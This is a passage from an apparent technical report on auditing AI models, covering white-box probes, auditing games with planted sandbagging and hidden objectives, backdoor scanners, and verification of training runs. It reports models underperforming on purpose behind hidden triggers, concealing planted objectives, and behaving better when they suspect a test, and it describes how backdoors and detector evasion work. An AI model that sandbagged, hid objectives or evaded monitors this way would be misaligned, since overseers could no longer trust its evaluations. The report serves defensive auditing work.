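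Some critics expect audits to turn into box-ticking, and the laws give them reason to, because a developer that writes its own safety framework can write one it is sure to pass. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. If a standard forced every auditor to use the same weak tests, auditors would issue many clean reports but learn little.

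The best protection is to start from a claim the buyer cares about. The grid operator could ask its auditor to find out whether anyone tampered with the code in the training data, and leave the method open. The auditor should then report what it did, what it found and what it could not check. With this assignment, the auditor can't finish without discovering anything, as it could if it only had to complete a form. Leaving the method open makes audits harder to compare, so regulators, who have to treat companies alike, will probably need some fixed tests as well.

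### Open-weight models

All of this assumes the buyer has a contract with someone. An operator that downloads an open-weight model usually accepts a standard licence, which permits it to use and modify the weights and disclaims nearly all responsibility for them. The developer promises no records, no interviews and no notice of known faults. The operator pays nothing and so has no payment to withhold. The AI Office can still investigate a general-purpose model offered in the EU, but the operator can't force it to investigate.

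If the licence doesn't grant audit rights, the operator can try to buy them. Some developers of open-weight models also sell hosting or support, and a large customer can ask for audit terms in that contract. The operator should agree these terms before it builds anything on the model, because afterwards it has little to bargain with.

More often, the operator gets the model through an intermediary, such as a cloud company that hosts it or a software firm that adapts it. The intermediary can't open the original developer's records, but it controls its own part of the chain, and the operator can demand:

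- the exact source of the weights and their digital fingerprint;
- a full account of any further training, compression or merging with other models, including the data used;
- the results of the intermediary's own tests, with the failures;
- notice before it replaces or changes the model;
- a right to audit its servers, staff and records of these steps;
- a commitment to pass on any warning it receives about the model and to pay for harm caused by its own changes.

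Suppose the software firm fine-tuned a downloaded coding model on the operator's old code. An audit can show which file the firm started from and what it added. If the firm introduced a flaw, the auditor has a fair chance of finding it. If the flaw was already in the download, the audit at least establishes that the firm's records do not explain it.

An intermediary that refuses these terms may be hiding something or may not know where its model came from, and neither is acceptable for software that runs an electricity grid. But the operator holds the weights, so unlike the customer of a closed model, it can have specialists examine them without anyone's permission.

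## Examining the model from the inside

The grid operator's specialists have white-box access to a downloaded coding model and want to know whether it writes weaker code under some condition that ordinary tests would miss. They should first check that they have the right file, because examining the wrong one would waste all the later work.

### The steps of a white-box audit

An operator that runs the model on its own servers can check within minutes whether the audited file and the file in service have the same digital fingerprint. Outsiders can't read the model file in a hosted service, so the auditor instead sends the same prompts to both versions and compares the probabilities they give to each next token. Tiny differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, but large ones suggest another version, a compressed copy or an extra instruction. A match means only that the later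 findings apply to the live model. A mismatch can be innocent. For example, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, padded a small open model with layers that do nothing, which changed the file but not the model's behaviour.

The next step is probing. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a conversation from the model's activations. The auditor collects examples with and without the property, records the activations h at one layer, and fits the numbers w and b so that

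P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained a probe for falsehood on 306 pairs of conversations. The two replies in a pair were identical, but one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would exceed it.

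A positive probe result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the information affects the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal signals that detected a planted trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the triggered behaviour. To test whether a signal has this control, the auditor can suppress it and see whether the behaviour stops. A negative result is weak evidence, because the probe may test for the wrong signal. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a planted trigger made a model switch languages, yet language probes still indicated English through the middle and later layers.

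Probes only look for properties the auditor has thought of. To find concepts that the model represents but does not voice, auditors can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. People or another model label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature labelled "security flaw" is active while the coding model writes a login page and describes it as secure, the auditor has reason to investigate, but not proof. The label may be wrong, or the model may be representing a flaw in order to avoid it. If no suspicious feature appears, the autoencoder may still have missed the concept, or the auditor's prompts may not have activated it.

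Other tools translate activations into sentences. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites work in which Anthropic used such a tool, along with probes, on its Claude Mythos Preview model. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In 6.5% of cases, its activations indicated this suspicion but its written reasoning did not mention it.

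Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model has but does not show. The auditor trains a copy of the model on one or a few correct solutions and then retests it. One worked example is too little to teach a model chemistry or hacking, so a large jump in the score suggests that the ability was already there. But on some tasks, one example is enough to raise the score. Most of the models that Taylor and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. If the score stays flat, the model may lack the ability, or the training examples may have been too different from the task on which it underperforms.

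The last step is to search the training data for a cause, which is much easier once the earlier steps have raised a suspicion. An auditor who suspects that the model writes weaker code for government users can pull out every training example that mentions a government agency and check the code in it. A cluster of flawed examples would explain the behaviour and show the developer what to remove. If the auditor finds none, the model may still have the flaw, because the cause may lie in undisclosed data or in examples that look harmless but pass on a trait, as happens in subliminal learning.

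### An auditing game with one planted objective

Researchers measure how well these methods work by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues reported such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that rate answers during reinforcement learning, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

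*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the one limited to queries, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The result supports deeper access, but it comes from one game that tested for one fault. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the score alone doesn't show which mattered more. A single failure might also reflect the team's skill or luck. The game included no sound models, so it doesn't show how often auditors would wrongly report a fault in one.

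### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately included models that did not sandbag (underperform on purpose). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. In a second phase it had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models.

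The table shows the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to report at least 90% confidence for both sandbaggers and no more than 50% for each honest model, so it may have exaggerated its confidence.

| Model | What the red team built | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
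| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. It recommended deploying only Cedar, the sandbagger it had missed. In the second phase, it again caught one of two sandbaggers and wrongly accused two of three honest models. There were too few models to estimate error rates reliably, but a buyer who had acted on either report would have rejected honest models and accepted a sandbagger.

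Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. It performed at full strength only when a meaningless string of symbols came before its instructions. Oak had an even less conspicuous trigger. It solved the hacking puzzles properly if the description of its tools used two-space indentation and did worse with the usual four, and a tester would be very unlikely to try two spaces by chance.

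Probes pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Double negatives set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak. Maple also looked suspicious, but only because the blue team had calibrated its probe on a small set of ordinary conversations. It no longer looked suspicious when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

Fine-tuning on a single correct solution worked best. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, and a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points if the blue team had had time to try it. But Baobab, an honest model, also gained 10 points on a hard science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging. That may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know the model's full ability, but it doesn't help much in deciding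 whether to trust the developer.

### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to unsolvable coding problems. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

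The agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then named ten behaviours the model might have. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets instructions and asks questions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings, which the target continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
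| User sampling with a helper | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues a reply whose first words the tool has chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | The agent reads about test conversations, many of them on sabotage | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

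None of the three best tools needs access to the model's internals. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it and given the model the weaker training not to admit it. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by almost four points. On the hardest models, which learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training, average success across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

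The agent often used good evidence poorly. In the coding case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those false admissions. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent or a skilled person might get more from the same tools.

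In some cases, a well-chosen tool can expose behaviour that ordinary chat rarely does. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat because it had no reason to claim to work there. With user sampling, the model itself wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An operator without the training data could use this method to get a rough idea of what kinds of users appeared in it.

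Every AuditBench model contains something for an auditor to find, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. An auditor who made ten guesses about what was wrong with a sound model would produce ten false leads.

### Censorship as a natural test

Casademunt and colleagues tested methods on information that models already withhold, rather than on faults planted by researchers. They used open-weight models that Chinese developers train to censor politically sensitive topics. These models sometimes give correct answers anyway, so they must have the knowledge.

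The researchers chose 90 questions on 12 topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers should contain, and another model to check them. For each method, they then counted how many of these facts two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models stated correctly and how many they contradicted.

Three methods worked best: letting the model continue a text outside the chat format, putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question, and fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty. Fine-tuning raised the share of facts recovered over ten replies from 26% to 73% in the smaller Qwen3 model. The training examples did not mention the censored topics, so the model must already have contained the facts. The first two methods also worked well on much larger models,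 including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the false answers.

Some of these methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Even filling the conversation with ordinary questions and answers helped, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat.

Detecting false answers was easier. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking the model directly whether it had said anything false was less reliable. The smaller Qwen3 model reported falsehoods more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

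The researchers had a large advantage over most auditors because they knew which topics the models censored and what the true answers were. The grid operator doesn't know what its coding model might be withholding. But if the model is Chinese, the auditor can first test their methods on the topics it censors. If those methods can't recover facts about Tiananmen Square, their failure to find a hidden coding fault is little evidence that there isn't one.

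### Are planted faults easier to find?

Together, the studies suggest that tools that succeed on planted faults do not always succeed elsewhere. User sampling was the second-best tool in AuditBench, but it made the censored Qwen3 models answer less honestly than ordinary questioning did. It was also unreliable in the sandbagging game. Text completion did well on both AuditBench and the censored models.

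One reason is that researchers usually plant a fault by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that this changes a small and easily interpreted part of the model's internal activity. A fault that develops over months of training on mixed data is likely to be more spread out. Results also depend on how the fault was planted. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because the model could continue such a document.

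But some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. On the other hand, the rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors. Earlier research has shown that such training can work, and a hostile developer would be free to use it.

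### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner that could automatically check each of an operator's downloaded models for backdoors. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It gets the model to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples it memorised in training, then tries those pieces as triggers and looks for unusual effects on the model's attention and outputs.

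According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, a case closer to the grid operator's worry.

The Hacker News (2026) repeats Microsoft's claim of a low false positive rate, but 13 clean models are too few to establish one. By the zero-failure calculation, the true rate could be as high as 21%. As with deployment filters, even a low rate produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. If one download in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 88% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, only one in 12 of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. A flag should therefore lead to closer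 examination rather than an accusation.

The scanner assumes that an attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, that the model memorised some of that data, and that the trigger is a fixed piece of text. It may miss a trigger that varies or depends on context. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, while Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried this approach on a backdoor of their own. Their alternative compares the suspect model with a public reference model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor trains the reference to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then runs both models on other prompts and scores each prompt x by the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

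score(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The reference model has learned the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so prompts at or near the trigger should score highest. In one test, a model gave politically slanted answers only to people who said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method ranked the relevant prompts well above the others, with a ranking quality of about 0.63, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.31. The researchers also tried to train a backdoor that would evade the method, but could not do so without weakening the backdoor.

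The method depends on having test prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a model write 518 groups of test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An operator with no such prompts might not detect the backdoor. The method could also miss a backdoor that the reference model shares, for example because both models descend from the same tampered model.

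A third scanner reads only the weights and never runs the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with well under a billion weights each. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor. A capable state can read the papers describing such scanners, so a clean result from any published scanner is better evidence against careless tampering than against tampering by such a state.

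### How far access, data and effort can replace one another

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more access, more queries and a larger probe. They trained thousands of probes on three audit tasks, using different combinations of these resources, and found that the most useful resource depended on the task.

One task was to estimate how differently a small model treats two groups of people. The answer depends only on the model's outputs, so more queries and larger probes helped most, while white-box access made little difference.

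Another task was to detect a developer that cheats by returning the model's answer to a different question. For this and the third task, the researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random dishonest reply above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08, and access to the layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, presumably because it retains more information about the question the model received.

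The third task was to detect false replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, to questions they had answered correctly at other times. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probes' score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data could not fully replace that one layer. Probes given 3,000 conversations but no layers scored 0.90, those given 100 conversations and one layer scored 0.92, and those given 3,000 conversations and one layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

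These figures are for lies told on instruction, the kind the probe was trained on. On other kinds, such as when a model falsely denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, the probe did no better than chance for two of the models. More data often made the results on other kinds worse, probably because the probe fitted its training examples more closely. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect should therefore test a probe on several kinds before relying on it.

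### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need white-box access by default wherever a model might be recognising tests, citing its own work with OpenAI on the model o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary customer can't edit a model's reasoning this way, and so would probably have seen a better-behaved model than the one in real use.

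Apollo asks for access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants evaluators to be able to do so too. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

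Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from these rules. Its evidence that models behave differently under test is good, but the evidence that white-box tools reliably catch the difference is weaker. Apollo says training can hide a problem from a model's outputs more easily than from its activations. That may be true, but in the sandbagging game, simple habits such as double negatives were enough to disrupt the probes. In AuditBench, a well-designed questioning method beat every white-box tool.

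Using deeper access also takes more staff time and computing power. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models and still ran out of time. Casademunt and colleagues could download the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, but the model was so large that they used only prompting methods on it. A grid operator that wants activations from a model of that size has to budget for computers as well as specialists.

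Developers of closed models worry most about theft and leaks. A version without safeguards would be especially valuable to a criminal. Apollo says deeper access can be secure if evaluators work in isolated environments, but leaves the details to future research. The secure arrangements described in the previous section would reduce the risk, though someone would have to build and pay for them.

The results from Goyal and colleagues suggest a compromise for some audits. A developer that will not hand over its weights could provide activations from the layer nearest the output, which gave most of the benefit in detecting lies. This would not be enough to detect swapped answers, where the layer nearest the input also mattered. It also would not allow fine-tuning, which was the best way to expose sandbagging.

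Some auditors get records but no access to the model. Goyal and colleagues note that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, so they could not test how it would behave in different circumstances. The grid operator, by contrast, holds the weights but usually has no training records.

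## Checking that the weights came from the declared training run

Training records tell the grid operator about its coding model only if its weights came from the run that the records describe. A developer could show an auditor a clean set of training data and then deliver a model trained on those data plus a few hundred poisoned files. The operator therefore needs evidence for three separate claims:

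- The weights in service are the ones the auditor examined.
- Those weights came from the declared training run.
- The run used the declared data and nothing else.

Checking that two weight files match takes minutes. Showing that the weights came from a particular training run requires records that the developer has to start keeping before training begins. Ruling out extra training data is the hardest, because a very small addition can be enough to plant a backdoor.

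### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a file's fingerprint, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that the delivered weights are the ones the auditor examined. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but the signature also passes this check if a thief or a dishonest employee used the secret key.

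The developer can also hash its training data. If it publishes one hash covering every document before training starts, it can't change the dataset later without being noticed. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that signs hashes of the data, the model and its test results during training. So far it covers only models that work on tables and images.

Hashing a training log protects it from later changes but doesn't show that it is true, because a developer can invent a log and then hash and sign it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger in which each entry is chained to the one before, but acknowledges that checking the ledger does not establish that the training ran as recorded.

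A customer of a hosted service can't hash the model's weights because they don't have the file. The provider can instead publish a hash of the weights and attach a cryptographic proof to an answer showing that it came from them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over about 2,000 tokens. It also lists a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a larger model, but that claim has not been peer-reviewed.

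### Checking a training transcript

To tie weights to a run, a verifier needs a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and intermediate weights that is complete enough to rerun parts of the training. An early scheme from 2021, called proof-of-learning, relied on such reruns. But researchers later found ways to forge a passing log for less than the cost of honest training, as *SciCheck* (2026) recounts. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a procedure to resist the forgeries published by then:

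1. Before training, the developer hashes every document d₁ to d_a, joins the hashes to a random number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁), …, H(d_a), r). A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer hands over the transcript, and the verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order.
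4. The verifier runs inexpensive statistical tests on every segment.
5. The verifier reruns some segments, both suspicious and random ones, and compares each result with the saved checkpoint.

The seed prevents two kinds of forgery. Without it, a developer could claim that training started from weights very close to the finished model, so the invented run would have to change them very little. The developer could also write documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. With the seed, changing one character in one document changes the starting weights and the order of all the documents, so the developer can't know what the weights will be when training reaches a given document. The developer can still try many values of r, however, so the transcript doesn't show how many other models the developer trained and rejected.

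In step 5, the verifier starts from checkpoint W₀, trains on the segment's data and gets weights Ŵ, which it compares with the developer's next checkpoint W₁:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. The segment passes if the error is below a set tolerance.

### Why reruns do not match exactly

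The verifier needs a tolerance because even an honest rerun on different chips gives slightly different weights. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different chips split up long sums differently, and the discrepancies carry over into later training steps.

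Someone could also exploit the tolerance to cheat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small changes to the weights, which could be enough to plant a backdoor.

Later work reduces the mismatch between chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and then rounds, which usually removes the difference. Two chips can still round a value in opposite directions when it lies almost halfway between two options, so the auditor then copies the developer's choice. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that produces bit-for-bit identical results on different chips. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and still allows a tolerance, which it sets from measured differences between honest runs.

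*OPEN-1B* (2026) used RepOps for an entire pretraining run and describes the result as the first fully auditable open-source language model. The release includes all the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that lets anyone rerun any step on an ordinary computer. RepOps made the main matrix calculations several times slower than usual.

Making training exactly repeatable slows it much less if the verifier uses the same kind of machine as the developer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). Some ways of splitting a larger model across chips are much harder to make repeatable.

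### How many segments to rerun

Rerunning random segments follows the same arithmetic as sampling training documents at random. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only one segment in a run of 100,000 is false, 300 reruns have about a 0.3% chance of including it, and the verifier would have to rerun 95,000 segments to reach 95%.

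An attacker could probably plant a backdoor by falsifying less than 1% of a run. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, the model processed 491,520 tokens in each training step, so a single step could hold 250 poisoned documents of nearly 2,000 tokens each. Poisoned documents may work less well concentrated in one step than spread through the run, but an attacker can test that in advance.

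Shorter segments reduce the computing power needed for reruns but require storing more checkpoints. Rerunning 300 of 100,000 equal segments uses 0.3% of the original computing power, while rerunning 300 of 1,000 uses 30%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill about 81 petabytes.

The verifier also needs hardware that can rerun a segment. If that is too expensive, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier could then check some of these shorter segments, repeating the process until they are short enough for it to rerun.

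The developer must commit to all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the verifier has chosen. Otherwise it could prepare honest versions of only those segments. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that random checks are good at deterring a cheat that has to stay hidden, because a single detection exposes it. Cheating is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught. A 0.3% chance of detection may not deter a state that wants a backdoor in an electricity grid. A cheat can also blame a mismatch on a memory fault, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand how they will investigate mismatches.

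### Statistical tests for missing and added data

The inexpensive tests in step 4 work because a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For a document d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on documents held out of training − loss on d

On average, this score is highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d, then slowly falls. If a segment's documents show no such peak, the model probably never trained on them. By scoring 1% of the documents, the researchers could detect invented checkpoints and segments where they had left out as little as 5% of the declared data. They estimate that these tests cost 1.3% as much as the training run.

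The memory test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to score. Other checks may detect large additions. When the researchers secretly added 5% of GitHub code to one segment of web text, the weights moved unusually far, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong. But they say a modest addition within a few segments would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

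*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program meant to close this gap. The program runs alongside training, signs a record of every weight update, including hashes of the data and a compressed summary of the weights, and replays a random 1% of updates as they happen. In tests on language models, it detected added and missing data with near certainty when the amounts were large enough for known poisoning attacks. When the researchers tried to change a finished model's behaviour without changing the summary of its weights, the summary exposed every meaningful change.

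This approach has two weaknesses. The checking program runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the behaviour of the program's deliberately obscured code. A capable state would have good reason to try. Liu and Sharma also spread their test attacks evenly over the run. At a 1% replay rate, the check has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but only about a 1% chance of catching a single false update.

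Reinforcement learning, often an important part of training a coding model, is a further difficulty. The model writes its own practice answers during training, so the developer can't hash them beforehand, and the seed in step 1 doesn't work. The developer can still save the answers and their ratings for a later rerun. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab and a project called slime have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Even with an exact rerun, the verifier still has to find out whether the developer invented the saved answers.

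### Cryptographic proofs of training

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the data or the weights. The developer commits to both with hashes, writes the training steps as equations, and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. A verifier can usually check the proof within seconds on an ordinary computer. If the underlying cryptography is secure, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

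Producing the proof is very slow, because it has to account for every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, takes 122 to 249 seconds. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the grid operator's supplier adapted a 13-billion-weight model in 1,000 such steps, one GPU would need about three days to prove them, which is practical for important software. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing systems prove an approximation of the calculation, not the exact one the chips performed.

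Proving a whole pretraining run is far beyond these systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition model. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Proofs are available for some simpler models. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for XGBoost, a decision-tree method commonly used for tabular data.

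Liang and colleagues avoid the cost by having the developer prove only how its weights score on test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. Although the system's name stands for proof of training, the proof doesn't show which run or data produced the weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for checking pretraining runs of models with 405 billion weights. They estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of training and could be ready for a first deployment in about three years. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during the run, and later prove only the parts an auditor picks. Devices on the network cables would separately record the traffic between machines, so the developer couldn't fabricate a run.

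This design relies on sampling, so it too can miss rare faults. An auditor who checks 4,605 entries in a table of results is almost certain to notice if 1% are wrong, but has only about a 4.5% chance of noticing if one in 100,000 is wrong. The paper lists 13 open problems, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models such as Kimi K2 that use only part of their network for each token.

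### Records attested by hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its GPUs and the links between them. If the protected program hashes every document it reads and signs the final weights, a verifier who trusts the manufacturer gets a record linking the weights to those documents without rerunning the training.

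This signature, called an attestation, identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is good. If the training code loads an extra file, the attestation is still valid, so someone has to read the code.

Scale is a problem too. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training large models entirely inside the most widely available protected processors is often impractical. It instead proposes a small protected program that recomputes random samples of an ordinary GPU's work, so rare cheating can again go undetected. *Atlas* (2025), a system for hardware-backed training records, leaves training across several protected machines to future work.

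For a defence ministry, the manufacturer may be the weakest point. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or their own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. This could check practically every property of a training run. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on progress with methods like these, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls on governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says cryptographic proof of training still needs research and development.

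The table compares the methods by the largest model in each test and the extra cost.

| Method | Example | Largest model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | Any weights file | No practical limit | Negligible |
| Statistical tests, with some reruns | Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus the reruns |
| Exact reruns on different chips | *OPEN-1B* | About 1 billion | Matrix calculations several times slower |
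| Signed updates with 1% replayed | Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Cryptographic proof | Fine-tuning, in Xia and colleagues | 13 billion, for single steps | About 1,000 times the step itself |
| Hardware attestation | *Atlas* | Not yet extended to training across several protected machines | Low, according to Xia and colleagues, but the buyer must trust the chip maker |

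### What a buyer can demand now

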